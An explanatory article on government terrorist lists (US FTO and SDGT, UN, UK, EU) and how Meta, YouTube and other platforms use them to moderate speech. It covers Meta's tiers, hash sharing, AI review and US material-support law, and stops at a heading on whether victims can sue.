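# How social media platforms use government terrorist lists to moderate speech

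## What is a terrorist list, and who decides which groups are on it?

A terrorist list is a register of groups, people and sometimes businesses that a government or an international body has formally named as terrorist. Governments use these lists to freeze money, bar travel and prosecute supporters. Social media companies also use them to decide whom their users may praise. When a US drone strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, Instagram took down posts that praised him, because the United States had listed the force he served in, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), in April 2019. Instagram's owner, Facebook (now Meta), cited US sanctions law and, in a statement to Coda Story, the listing of "the IRGC and its leadership". Twitter, an American company under the same laws, told CNN (2020) that it was leaving such posts up.

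No single world list of terrorist groups exists. States have never agreed on a legal definition of terrorism, so each list is based on its own statute or resolution and has its own criteria for adding groups and procedure for removing them. The American lists matter most here because the largest platforms are American companies.

### The US list of Foreign Terrorist Organizations

Congress created the list of Foreign Terrorist Organizations (FTOs) in 1996 and let the Secretary of State decide which groups are on it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO) List* (2025), a group must meet three tests. It must be foreign, it must engage in terrorism or "terrorist activity" or keep the capability and intent to do so, and it must threaten the security of US nationals or the defence, foreign relations or economic interests of the United States.

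That last test is very broad. A group that has never harmed an American can meet it by threatening US foreign relations, and in 1999 a federal appeals court in Washington held that judges may not review the Secretary's finding on it because it is a political question. The test of violence is also broad, because the statute borrows two definitions and a group need only meet one. Immigration law defines "terrorist activity" by the act (hijacking, assassination and so on) and puts little weight on motive, while a separate foreign relations statute defines "terrorism" as "premeditated, politically motivated violence" against noncombatants. The immigration definition can therefore cover drug cartels, which the State Department began to list in February 2025.

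The published decision is short. In the Federal Register's *Foreign Terrorist Organization Designation of Los Choneros and Los Lobos* (2025), which concerns two Ecuadorian gangs, the Secretary of State reports reviewing an administrative record, consulting the Attorney General and the Treasury Secretary, and finding "a sufficient factual basis" for the designation. The government does not publish the record, which draws partly on intelligence. The listing takes effect when the decision is published.

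From then on, anyone under US jurisdiction who knowingly gives the group "material support or resources" commits a crime. Foreigners who belong to it cannot enter the country, and the authorities can deport some who are already there. The Treasury may also order US banks to block the group's assets. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that as of 2013 the Treasury had blocked only about $22 million, relating to 7 of the 59 groups then listed.

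A group can challenge its listing in the appeals court within 30 days, but the court relies on the government's record, including classified parts that the group never sees. Later, the group can petition the Secretary of State, who must review every listing at least once every five years even without a petition. The Secretary must revoke a listing if the circumstances behind it have changed enough or if national security warrants it. Congress can also revoke a listing by statute. The Congressional Research Service lists 21 removals since 1997. One of the groups removed was the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an Iranian opposition group that the State Department took off the list in 2012, after 15 years and repeated court challenges.

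The list is growing quickly from the 81 groups it held in September 2025. The National Counterterrorism Center's *FTO Logos and Emblems, as of July 2026* (2026), a chart meant to help officials recognise a group's symbols on a person's devices, lists 96. The additions include Iraqi militias, Brazilian and Colombian gangs, the Lebanese and Sudanese branches of the Muslim Brotherhood, and small European far-left groups such as Antifa Ost. More Latin American gangs have been added since, bringing the total to about a hundred.

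### The sanctions list for "global terrorists"

President George W. Bush created the category of Specially Designated Global Terrorist (SDGT) by executive order on September 23, 2001, after the September 11 attacks. It is a sanctions tool with a much broader reach than the FTO list. The State Department or the Treasury can list a person, a charity or a company. US authorities then freeze any assets they can reach, and Americans may not do business with the listed party. The government gives no advance warning, since that would give the party time to move its assets. A listed party can seek removal by asking the Treasury to reconsider or by going to court, and the department that made the listing can also withdraw it.

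The order also covers those who fund or supply a listed party, and firms that a listed party owns or controls, so a party can be listed for its financial ties as well as for violence. The Intercept's *Revealed*, which made Facebook's internal blacklist public in 2021, found nearly 1,000 terrorism entries sourced to the SDGT list, some with the passport and phone numbers from the official version. That figure is only a rough minimum for the size of the US list, which has grown since. The names Facebook had taken from US terrorism sanctions included the British-based aid organisation Palestinian Relief and Development Fund and the Iran Tractor Manufacturing Company. The Treasury had sanctioned the tractor maker in 2018 as part of a business network that it said financed an Iranian militia, though nobody had accused the company itself of attacking anyone.

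Politicians appear on the list as well. The State Department added Ismail Haniyeh, the head of Hamas's political bureau, through the Federal Register's *E.O. 13224 Designation of Ismail Haniyeh* (2018). After Haniyeh was assassinated in 2024, Meta removed posts of condolence by Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim. According to The Express Tribune's *Meta acknowledges error in removing Malaysian PM Anwar's comments on Haniyeh assassination* (2024), Meta, which bans praise of Hamas, then apologised for "an operational error" and restored the posts with a label marking them as newsworthy. The company said in a note that the posts still broke its rules but had been left up for public awareness, according to The Star's *Meta sorry for removing content* (2024).

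Many groups are on both US lists. For example, every group that the State Department made an FTO between January and September 2025 is also an SDGT. But the lists don't always match, even for chapters of the same movement. Rubio (2026), in *Terrorist Designations Of Muslim Brotherhood Chapters*, announced that the Lebanese chapter would become both an FTO and an SDGT, while the Treasury would handle the Egyptian and Jordanian chapters. Neither of those chapters was among the 96 FTOs in July.

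### The kingpin, UN, British and European lists

Four other lists come up often in arguments about platforms. One is the US narcotics kingpin list, which Meta's rules draw on alongside the FTO and SDGT lists even though it is not a terrorist list.

| List | Who decides | What a listing does | How a name comes off | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US narcotics kingpin list (1999) | The president names major foreign traffickers; the Treasury adds their helpers and front companies | Freezes US assets and bars Americans from dealings | Petition to the Treasury, or a lawsuit | More than 2,000 people and firms named between 2000 and the late 2010s |
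| UN Security Council list for Islamic State and al-Qaeda (1999) | A committee of the Council's 15 members, by consensus | Obliges every UN member state to freeze assets, block travel and cut off arms | The committee agrees, or an independent ombudsperson recommends removal and the Council's members do not overrule it | 250 people and 90 groups and firms in 2025 |
| UK list of proscribed organisations (2000) | The Home Secretary, with Parliament's approval | Makes it a crime to belong to the group, invite support for it or display its symbols | Application to the Home Secretary, then appeal to a special tribunal | Just over 80 groups in 2025, plus 14 under older Northern Ireland law |
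| EU terrorist list (2001) | The member governments, unanimously, on the basis of an earlier decision by a national authority | Freezes assets and forbids anyone in the EU to provide funds | Review at least every six months, or a case in the EU courts | 20 groups and 15 people in 2025 |

The UN list has the widest legal force but the narrowest scope. It covers only Islamic State, al-Qaeda and those linked to them, so it leaves out Hamas and the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the United States has designated as Foreign Terrorist Organizations (FTOs) since 1997. A platform that followed only the UN list would have a much shorter list than one that followed the US list, with far more international agreement on each name.

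### Where the lists disagree, and what else they are for

The Abu Nidal Organization, a Palestinian group known for its attacks in the 1980s, was removed from the US Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO) list in June 2017, but Public Safety Canada's *Currently listed entities* still includes it. The Canadian list also includes 764, an online network that preys on children, which was not an FTO in July 2026. Such differences don't always mean that governments disagree about who is a terrorist. The Abu Nidal Organization had been dormant for years when the United States removed it, and Canada may still list it more because it is slow to update its list than because it views the threat differently.

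Britain and the UN's human rights chief disagree about whether Palestine Action should be treated as a terrorist group. The group, founded in 2020, campaigns in Britain against support for Israel. The British government banned it in 2025, after the authorities charged five members with breaking into an air force base and spraying red paint on two aircraft. The UN's human rights chief objected that Britain was applying counterterrorism law to conduct "that is not terrorist in nature". In August 2026 the US State Department sided with Britain and put the group and two others under terrorism sanctions, as part of a campaign against what it calls a resurgence of far-left terrorism. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *State Department advances Trump crackdown on ‘far-left terrorism’* (2026) describes the dispute over that campaign. The department argues that governments have long overlooked left-wing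 terrorism. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a nonpartisan research centre, found in 2025 that left-wing attacks in the United States were on course to outnumber far-right ones for the first time in 30 years, but that they had risen from very low levels and killed far fewer people than jihadist or right-wing attacks. Both sides can cite this study, but it doesn't settle whether spraying paint on aircraft is terrorism.

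Governments openly acknowledge that they list groups partly for reasons other than the danger they pose. The U.S. Department of State's 2017 web page *Foreign Terrorist Organizations* describes listing as a means of "pressuring groups to get out of the terrorism business". Pressure was also the aim of listing the cartels, according to an Associated Press report published by 95.5 WSB, *Trump list of US-designated 'foreign terrorist organizations' in Latin America grows* (2026). The report counts 22 Latin American and Caribbean criminal groups on the Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO) list by mid-November 2026, eight of them Mexican. Anyone whom Washington sees as aiding the groups also comes under pressure, and Mexico's government has come under heavy pressure. The report also describes the policy as a pretext for the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and for dozens of attacks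 on alleged drug boats that killed more than 200 people.

The same mixture is evident when groups are removed from the lists. The State Department listed the Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen, on January 19, 2021, the last full day of President Trump's first term. The Biden administration removed them 28 days later out of concern for aid deliveries to Yemen, though their capacity for violence had hardly changed. The second Trump administration put them back in March 2025. Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, the Syrian group that grew out of al-Qaeda's local branch, lost its FTO listing in July 2025 and its SDGT listing in August 2026, after its leader had become Syria's president. Willkie's *U.S. removes Syria from State Sponsor of Terrorism list* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, gives Secretary Rubio's explanation that the new government had joined the coalition against Islamic State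 and was carrying out operations against the group.

The listings are still not arbitrary. Most FTOs have killed civilians, and a foreign ministry can reasonably use a listing as leverage over a violent group. But a listing reflects both a judgement about what the group has done and a judgement about what listing it might achieve, and a platform that copies the name adopts both judgements.

### How platforms came to use the lists

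Facebook's restrictions seem to go back to 2012, when members of Congress and UN officials were growing alarmed about terrorist recruitment online. The company added a ban on "organizations with a record of terrorist or violent criminal activity" to its rules. The ban covered who could be on the site, and it has since grown into a detailed code on what everyone else may say about such organisations.

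Islamic State turned a minor rule into a political problem when, from 2014, it published beheading videos and recruited through ordinary social media accounts. After attacks in Europe and the United States, politicians began to hold the companies partly responsible. By February 2016, Twitter had suspended more than 125,000 accounts in under a year, most of them connected with the group. In 2017, Britain's Home Secretary, Amber Rudd, travelled to Silicon Valley to press the companies, and Germany passed a law with fines of up to 50 million euros for platforms that were slow to remove hateful posts.

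By 2017, YouTube already barred terrorists from holding accounts and removed videos that showed gore or preached hate. In June of that year, it said that inflammatory religious videos within its rules could stay up, behind a warning and without advertising. Within months, it had begun to remove videos featuring people and groups on the US or British terrorist lists even if the videos contained no violence or hatred, according to the Reuters report in Fortune's *Google Is Removing More Extremist YouTube Videos Amid Increasing Government Pressure* (2017). YouTube reasoned that listed people would upload such material themselves if they could have accounts, so it should not matter that somebody else had uploaded it.

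The change became visible when YouTube took down hundreds of videos of Anwar al-Awlaki, an al-Qaeda recruiter whom the US Treasury listed in 2010 and a US drone strike killed in 2011. The videos showed him lecturing on the history of Islam, long before he called for violence against the United States. Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights defended the removal, arguing that a platform has to bar all content from a man whose business is recruiting people to kill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had urged companies to be cautious and open in how they responded to government pressure. Moderators needed only to check government listings to see who counted as a terrorist. But YouTube exempted news clips and educational videos about terrorism, so they also had to distinguish real news footage from footage that militants had overlaid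 with their own commentary.

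## What may users say about a listed group?

On Facebook and Instagram, users may report what a listed group has done, discuss it neutrally or condemn it. They may not justify the group's violence and, for most listed groups, may not share the group's statements without comment. Much ordinary speech falls between these categories, such as gratitude for a hospital the group runs. How Meta treats that speech depends on where it has placed the group on its internal list, and a US listing determines that placement.

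### Meta's two tiers

Meta's *Dangerous organisations and individuals* (the DOI policy), one of the company's public Community Standards, sets out the rule. Meta uses the policy to designate groups, people and violent events, and sorts the groups and people into two tiers. Tier 1, which has the stricter limits, contains terrorist groups, hate groups and criminal organisations, including everyone the United States has named as an FTO, an SDGT or a narcotics kingpin.

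The policy sets no further test for a US-listed party, although Meta has its own definition of a terrorist. That definition covers only a "non-state actor" that commits, advocates or substantially supports planned violence against civilians to coerce a population or government for a political, religious or ideological aim. The IRGC is a branch of Iran's armed forces, so it falls outside the definition and is in Tier 1 only because the US lists it.

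Meta also makes its own designations. *Our Approach To Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, which Meta updated in October 2026, describes an internal process for assessing a group's behaviour online and offline, and above all its ties to violence. Meta does not publish the resulting list, arguing that doing so would create security and legal risks and help dangerous groups evade its systems. The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta funds to review its content decisions, objected again in *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025) that users cannot tell whose words they are forbidden to repeat. Meta had agreed in June 2024 to at least link its policy to the public US lists, but it had not done so when the Board published that decision in October 2025.

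Tier 2 is for armed groups that fight soldiers or other fighters and do not intentionally target civilians. It also covers groups that prepare or advocate violence, whether or not they have committed any, and groups that repeatedly spread hate. In March 2026, Meta narrowed its approach to some loose movements. It announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would remove content about QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, and Antifa when the post also contained signs of a threat. But the US lists Antifa Ost, a German group, as an FTO, so it belongs in Tier 1, where a friendly mention can be enough for removal.

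Meta applies three bans to designated groups. Under the ban on "representation", groups in both tiers may not have accounts or pages, nobody may run one for them, and users may not declare themselves members. The ban on "glorification" also covers both tiers. Meta defines it as justifying a group's violent or hateful acts, celebrating them as an achievement, or wishing to join. One of its examples of a banned sentence is "Hizbul Mujahideen is winning the war for a free and independent Kashmir". The policy allows peaceful political advocacy, so a user may call for an independent Kashmir but may not celebrate the armed group's progress towards it.

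The tiers differ in the third ban, on "support". Users may not raise money, send goods or find recruits for a group in either tier. For Tier 1 groups, Meta also removes calls to action on the group's behalf and "channelling", its term for passing on a group's communications without a caption that reports, neutrally discusses or condemns them.

Meta also has a rule on unclear references to Tier 1 groups. It may remove a joke whose point is uncertain, a picture without a caption, or a positive remark that does not glorify violence or hate. It expects users to make their intent plain, and if they have not, "we default to removing content". One reason for this default is that supporters could easily evade a ban on explicit praise alone, for example by posting a portrait of a dead commander without a caption as a tribute. But Meta may also remove the same portrait when someone posts it for another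 reason and assumes that their friends will understand.

### From "praise" to "glorification"

Until December 2023, Meta banned "praise" of designated groups, whether for a bombing or a flood relief effort. In an internal memo obtained by The Intercept, Meta conceded that this "catch-all policy approach" also removed social and political discourse and was causing enforcement problems. Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals (DOI) Policy Update* (2024) publicly reported feedback that the company's definition of praise was too broad and announced a more "proportionate" one.

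The company split the old category in two. It kept the ban on glorification but allowed other references to a designated group if they belonged to one of 11 kinds of discussion, such as elections, peace agreements and disaster relief. A user who welcomed a ceasefire signed by a Tier 1 group risked removal under the old rule but has a recognised defence under the new one.

Critics doubted that the new wording would change much. Ángel Díaz, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told The Intercept that "glorification" was as vague as "praise", and the outlet found that Meta defined the two in almost the same words. David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation could not find a general principle behind the memo's many worked examples, and two of them support his criticism. Under the memo, a post arguing that the September 11 attacks would not have happened without American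 aggression abroad counts as glorification, but a post that responds to Taliban advances in Afghanistan by suggesting that Washington reassess its strategy is allowed. The first post gives a cause for the attacks without excusing them, though Meta could reply that it shifts blame away from the attackers. The second is allowed even though it implies that the Taliban's violence was working. A moderator with a few seconds for each post would struggle to reach either decision from the definition.

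The burden of proof also stayed with users. According to the memo, "the onus is on the user to prove" that a post fits a permitted category. Designated groups still cannot hold accounts, even when an armed movement is also a political party. Mona Shtaya, of the Tahrir Institute for Middle East Policy, welcomed the change but pointed out that Facebook users may now discuss such a party's election campaign while the party may not campaign there.

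Meta's rules became tighter for some groups. Meta had previously used three tiers, and Díaz noted that the ban on glorification did not cover the lowest, which seemed to consist largely of right-wing militias and conspiracy networks. The two-tier system that Meta announced in January 2024 applies the ban to both tiers.

### The public exceptions and the longer internal list

The DOI policy names three kinds of permitted discussion, which Meta groups together as social and political discourse. The first is news reporting, such as "Breaking news: Al-Shabab claimed responsibility for the attack in Somalia". The second is neutral discussion, which covers facts, questions and commentary that express no positive judgement, such as a comparison of the threats from al-Qaeda and Islamic State. The third is condemnation, which includes mockery as well as disgust. Elsewhere, the policy allows satire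 and discussion of a designated person's human rights.

Moderators work from a longer list of twelve entries, which Meta gave to the Oversight Board during the Syrian case and the Board published. Besides the three public entries, it covers elections, the work of parliaments and governments, truces, treaties, disaster relief, local community services, human rights, satire and legal discussion. It is nearly the same as the list The Intercept had found in the memo, but it adds legal discussion and makes some allowance for fiction. A post qualifies only if it names one of these subjects or is unmistakably about one. It is hard for users to write posts that fit categories they don't know about, and the Board criticised Meta for the gap between its public and internal rules.

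Whether a post stays up can depend on its caption, as two posts from Syria show. On November 28, 2024, as the rebels of Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham advanced against the Assad government, a self-described journalist posted a video of a speech by one of the group's commanders. The commander urged his fighters to attack and told Assad's soldiers that they could flee, defect or be killed. The journalist's caption gave the commander's name and two hashtags for the offensive. On December 7, the day before the rebels entered Damascus, another user posted a photograph of the group's leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, with an extract from a speech he gave that day and no caption. Meta removed both posts as channelling. It decided that the journalist's caption did not count as reporting because it only restated what was already in the video.

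The Board agreed that both posts broke the rule, and added that even brief commentary might have made them acceptable. A majority still told Meta to restore them because of their news value. Syrians whose government controlled the press needed to know where the fighting was heading, and people who fear surveillance have good reason to write as little as possible. The majority also thought Meta's rules favoured one side of the war. Users could post threats against the rebels, because Meta allows calls for violence against designated groups, but they could not post the rebels' threats against Assad's army. A minority would have left both posts down because they relayed orders to kill without comment and contained little that would help civilians stay safe.

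Meta has a serious reason to be strict, because if anyone may repost a group's statements, the group no longer needs its own account. But a caption doesn't reliably show who is spreading propaganda. A committed supporter who knows the rule can add a neutral line in seconds, so the rule most reliably catches people who don't know they need one.

Meta only occasionally exempts a post from its rules because it is newsworthy. Ordinary moderators cannot grant this allowance, which Meta used to restore the Malaysian prime minister's condolences for Haniyeh. Its policy staff granted 32 allowances across all its rules between June 2023 and June 2024, and none in the months before Assad fell.

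### YouTube and the other platforms

YouTube ties itself less closely to government lists. Under its *Violent extremist or criminal organizations policy*, designations by governments and international bodies are among the "many factors" the company considers when deciding which groups the policy covers. YouTube terminates a channel if it reasonably believes that the holder belongs to a designated terrorist organisation, such as one on the FTO list or one designated by the UN. The policy does not commit YouTube to treating every person and company on the much longer SDGT list as a terrorist.

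For everyone else, YouTube's central rule bans content "intended to praise, promote, or aid" violent extremist or criminal organisations. The detailed prohibitions mostly concern violence. Users may not praise a group's violent acts, recruit for it or raise money for it. They may not praise or memorialise a prominent terrorist "in order to encourage others to carry out acts of violence". That last condition looks more lenient than Meta's rule on unclear references, since a respectful obituary would pass. But YouTube's list of examples also includes celebrating terrorist leaders or organisations in songs and memorials, without mentioning that purpose, so an uploader cannot be sure which version a reviewer will apply.

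YouTube is stricter about what the groups themselves produce. It bans their material, whoever uploads it, and gives unmodified re-uploads as an example. It may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work, and for content in the public interest, such as parliamentary proceedings and campaign speeches. But it asks uploaders to explain the context in the video or audio itself. A written caption can protect a Facebook post that shares a militia leader's speech, but a YouTube uploader would be safer editing the clip or talking over it.

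Other platforms publish shorter rules. X bars accounts that affiliate with or promote violent groups. Its policy has long allowed exceptions for groups that have reformed, joined a peace process or had members elected to public office, so it could allow some movements that Meta bans entirely. TikTok also bans violent extremists, and its 2023 guidelines treated armed groups that mainly fight states as a separate class, a little like Meta's Tier 2. Telegram's terms forbid users to promote violence on public channels, and the company blocks channels linked to Islamic State, but that ban does not cover private chats.

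### Four sentences under three rules

The table below applies the rules to an imaginary armed group, the Northern Front, which runs clinics and has just attacked an army barracks. In the first column of verdicts, the United States has listed the group as an FTO, so Meta has it in Tier 1. In the second, the United States has not listed it, and Meta has placed it in Tier 2 as a group that fights soldiers. In the YouTube column, the group is also an FTO, and the user speaks the sentence or plays the quotation in a video. The verdicts are the writer's reading of the rules, and neither company has ruled on these sentences.

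| What the user posts | Meta, Tier 1 | Meta, Tier 2 | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| News: "The Northern Front has claimed this morning's attack on the barracks." | Stays up as news reporting | Stays up | Stays up |
| Unexplained quotation from the leader: "Our people will be free by spring." | Comes down as channelling | Stays up, because channelling is not material support | Comes down if the clip is the group's own footage; otherwise unclear |
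| Praise of its clinics: "The Northern Front's clinic treated my mother when nobody else would." | May come down as a positive but unclear reference | Stays up, because it does not glorify violence or hate | Probably stays up, though the general ban on praise could catch it |
| Praise of an attack: "The attack on the barracks was a glorious victory." | Comes down as glorification | Comes down as glorification | Comes down as praise of a violent act |

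The sentence about the clinic is the hardest to judge. Under Tier 1, Meta may remove it as a positive remark about a terrorist group, even though it clearly does not praise killing. But the internal list of permitted subjects includes "local community services", and a moderator who thought of that category might well leave the post up. Users cannot tell from the public policy that the category exists.

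The two Meta columns cover the same group, attack and words, and differ only in whether the US has listed the group. A listing changes the result for the quotation and probably for the clinic. The news report stays up in either tier, and the praise of the attack comes down in both. So a US listing matters most for speech that neither reports violence nor celebrates it.

### How a post comes down

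Most terrorism removals begin with software. Meta uses AI to look for designated groups in video, images, audio, text and logos. Meta (2025) reported removing more than 19 million pieces of terrorism content from Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2024. It said it had found 99.6% of the Facebook content it acted on under its rules on dangerous organisations before any user reported it. That percentage leaves out whatever Meta failed to find and does not show how many of the removals were right, though people often misread it as a success rate.

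Meta kept this automated search in January 2025, when it made changes intended to allow more speech. It stopped scanning for less serious violations and began to wait for users to complain, but it kept scanning for terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. Meta (2026) still described terrorism as a target of its proactive enforcement. Because this exception covers terrorism as a whole subject, the grateful sentence about a clinic is exposed to the same search as beheading videos and recruitment, for which scanning is easy to defend.

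Software can detect copies of removed videos and images without judging their meaning. When a platform removes a file, it can store a hash, a string of characters computed from the file that works as a fingerprint. Software then compares new uploads with the stored hashes and can block a copy before anyone sees it. Google's *Hash sharing* explains that YouTube and its partners set up a shared database of hashes in 2016, which the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) now runs. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the forum in 2017, and it has since become an independent organisation. By 2023, 13 companies were using the database, up from four, and it held more than 400,000 distinct hashes. YouTube added over 45,000 of them that year.

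The members at first limited the database to groups on the UN Security Council's sanctions list, which left out nearly all far-right violence. That limit became hard to defend in March 2019, when a white supremacist who belonged to no group on the list livestreamed his murder of worshippers at mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. GIFCT responded with a protocol for sharing hashes of an attacker's livestream soon after an attack, and members used it after shootings in Halle, Glendale, Buffalo and Memphis. In 2021, GIFCT opened the database to attackers' manifestos and to publications carrying a terrorist group's branding. In 2022, after an attack in Rajasthan, it first used a related procedure for footage that the attackers had recorded but not broadcast live. Members can now include some content because of what it is, even if no government has listed the person or group that made it.

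Each member company is supposed to check matched content against its own rules, and a match does not oblige it to remove anything. The check matters because a hash identifies the footage but not why someone posted it, so a war crimes investigator and an Islamic State supporter who upload the same clip produce the same match.

Users can report posts as well. In Syria, somebody reported the journalist's video almost at once, and Meta took it down within 15 minutes, after almost 5,000 views. Its software caught the photograph of al-Sharaa within minutes without any report. In October 2025 the European Commission accused Meta of giving Facebook and Instagram users no easy way to flag illegal content, including terrorist material, according to The Irish Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online* (2025). Citing Meta's EU filings, Social Media Today (2026) found that reports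 of terror-related content on Instagram rose by almost 38% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Over a few months of 2026, Meta's moderation staff for the EU fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900. The rise in reports may reflect more terrorist material, or partly Instagram's growing audience in the EU.

Language models are taking over much of the review that people used to do. Citing the Financial Times, heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reported that the models had replaced half of all requests for human review, and that Meta wanted them to handle nine out of ten tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, Meta told the Financial Times that in tests since March its models had made 13% fewer errors than people and caught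 10% more violations, but some of its staff think the change is too quick. Better models could help with satire and slang, which older software handled badly. However, they cannot identify an intention that the user never expressed, and Meta's rule for Tier 1 groups treats an unstated intention as a reason for removal. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) confirms that people still make the final decision when users appeal against the closure of an account.

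In late 2025 Meta began publishing its worldwide "enforcement precision", the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so about one removal in eleven on Facebook was a mistake. These figures cover all of Meta's rules, so the rate for terrorism could be better or worse, and it may vary by language. If the terrorism rate were the same, 19 million removals in a quarter would include more than one and a half million errors. Meta counts a removal as correct when the post broke its rules, so taking down the sentence about the clinic could count as correct.

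Removal usually brings a strike against the account, and enough strikes lead to suspension or closure. Meta treats violations of the DOI policy as especially serious. It gave both Syrian users a severe strike, which counts for more than an ordinary one, stopped them from broadcasting live, and made their pages harder to find. Many people who break Meta's rules can remove a first strike by taking a short course. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) counts more than two million strikes removed this way in three months. Nearly half of the users who answered Meta's questions had not known the rule they broke. But the course clears only non-severe strikes, so it would not have helped the Syrians. YouTube usually starts more leniently, with a warning that the user can clear through training. It may close a channel after three strikes within 90 days, and can do so at once for severe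 abuse.

Users can appeal to Meta, except where it sees what its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* calls "extreme safety concerns". They can then appeal to the Oversight Board, which chooses the cases it hears. Both Syrian users appealed to Meta, which upheld its decisions, and then to the Board. By the time the Board ordered Meta to restore the posts in October 2025, ten months had passed and al-Sharaa was Syria's president.

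## Does the law require platforms to remove praise of listed groups?

No federal law in the United States requires platforms to remove a user's own praise of a listed group, and one that did would probably violate the First Amendment. In Britain, some praise of a banned group is a crime, and platforms must remove criminal posts once they know of them. The European Union requires platforms to remove incitement to terrorism when an authority orders it, but does not require them to remove all praise of terrorist groups.

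The answer under US law is confusing because people use the word "support" for three different things. A platform might give a listed group an account, carry the group's messages when somebody else posts them (as the two Syrian users wanted), or let people with no tie to the group praise it. The legal risk is real for giving the group an account, smaller for carrying its messages, and close to nil for allowing praise.

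### The crime of material support

Platforms worry most about section 2339B of the U.S. federal criminal code, *Providing material support or resources to designated foreign terrorist organizations*. Anyone who knowingly gives an FTO such support faces up to 20 years in prison, or life if someone dies as a result. Support can be almost any property or service, including communications equipment, training and expert advice.

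A defendant meets the law's "knowingly" requirement by knowing either that the United States has listed the group or that the group engages in terrorism. Prosecutors don't have to show that the defendant wanted to help with violence or knew what the group would do with the help. Elena Kagan, arguing for the government before the Supreme Court in 2010, explained why: "Hezbollah builds bombs. Hezbollah also builds homes" (quoted in Douek, 2025, *The Long Online Shadow of the Material Support Law*). Kagan said Congress had decided that anyone who helps with the homes also helps with the bombs.

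Meta knows that Hezbollah is an FTO. If an account is a "service", knowingly letting Hezbollah's press office keep one could fit the words of the statute. No court has ruled on whether it does.

The Supreme Court came closest to answering this question in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). A human rights group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) and the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka, both designated foreign terrorist organizations, how to settle disputes peacefully and petition the United Nations. The Court ruled 6–3 that Congress could make even this a crime. The majority reasoned that peaceful help frees a group's resources for violence and gives it legitimacy, which makes recruiting and fundraising easier.

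But the ruling covers only speech connected with the group. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (as edited by Gillman, Graber and Whittington), Chief Justice Roberts limits the crime to what people say to a foreign group they know to be terrorist, on its orders, or "in coordination with" it. The plaintiffs could still "say anything they wish on any topic", including the PKK. Roberts added that the Court was not suggesting that a ban on independent speech would be constitutional.

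So someone who writes, on their own initiative, that Hezbollah runs good clinics does not commit this crime. A platform that leaves the post up probably does not either, since neither has dealt with Hezbollah. Even praise of an attack is usually lawful in the United States. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish advocacy of violence only when the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

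In his *Holder* dissent, excerpted in the ICRC's *United States of America, Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, Justice Breyer objects that the majority's argument about legitimacy has no natural limit because it applies just as strongly to independent advocacy. That seems right, since a popular singer's praise probably does more for Hezbollah's standing than a seminar on UN procedure. Breyer meant this as a reason to reject the argument, but a cautious company lawyer could read it as a sign that a later Court might allow restrictions on independent advocacy. Roberts's sentence about independent speech makes that unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

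The Court also did not say how to tell coordinated advocacy from independent advocacy, a question Bricker examines in a law journal article. The distinction matters most when users repost a group's own messages. A user who reposts a commander's speech because it is news acts independently, while one who reposts it because the group's media office asked is arguably working for the group. Because the platform sees the same video in both cases, Meta's ban on channelling has a legal rationale that a ban on praise lacks. However, a platform that did not know about the media office's request would have a good defence.

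Some lawyers read the statute more broadly. Alexander Tsesis, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, has argued that its plain words cover platforms that refuse to take down "terrorist information and advocacy". In *Terrorist Speech on Social Media* (2017), Tsesis proposes a further law, based on existing doctrines about imminent harm, true threats and material support, that would let the federal government restrict dangerous terrorist messages online. Such a law would face a demanding test in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism, Violent Extremism, and the Internet* (2019) explains that the government must normally show that a restriction on political speech is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing attacks is a compelling interest, but a ban on all praise would not be narrowly tailored.

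### Sanctions and the exemption for information

Americans may not provide services to anyone on the SDGT list, which again raises the question of whether an account is a service. Platforms have more protection under these sanctions. Most US sanctions are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and Congress has barred presidents from using that act to restrict personal communication that transfers nothing of value, or the exchange of information or "informational materials", such as books, films and news. OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, states in its public guidance that constitutionally protected speech by Americans does not violate them.

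OFAC has sometimes been stricter. In 2022 it refused to let the Foundation for Global Political Exchange, an American nonprofit, invite sanctioned Lebanese politicians to speak at a conference in Beirut. According to Douek, OFAC told the organisers that "the provision of a platform for them to speak" counted as a service. That wording could also describe what a social media company provides. The foundation sued, and OFAC revoked the refusal in *Case No. MUL-2022-904838-1* (2024).

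The reversal is narrow. The law firm Hogan Lovells sets out the conditions in *OFAC takes the position that certain kinds of SDN participation in public* (an SDN is a party on the Treasury's main sanctions list). No money or anything else of value could change hands, nobody could give or receive specialised training, and the event could not be held on a sanctioned person's behalf. A free account resembles a speaking slot in some ways, but it also comes with hosting, audience figures and perhaps a share of advertising revenue, which look more like things of value. And in 2021 the Justice Department shut down websites that it said were owned or controlled by sanctioned Iranian and Iraqi bodies, on the ground that American servers were providing them with "website and domain services".

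All of these disputes were about what a sanctioned party itself received, and none involved a member of the public who praised one. The exemption also applies only to sanctions law, not to the separate crime of material support, so it may not protect a platform that hosts a group on both US lists.

### Can victims sue the platforms?

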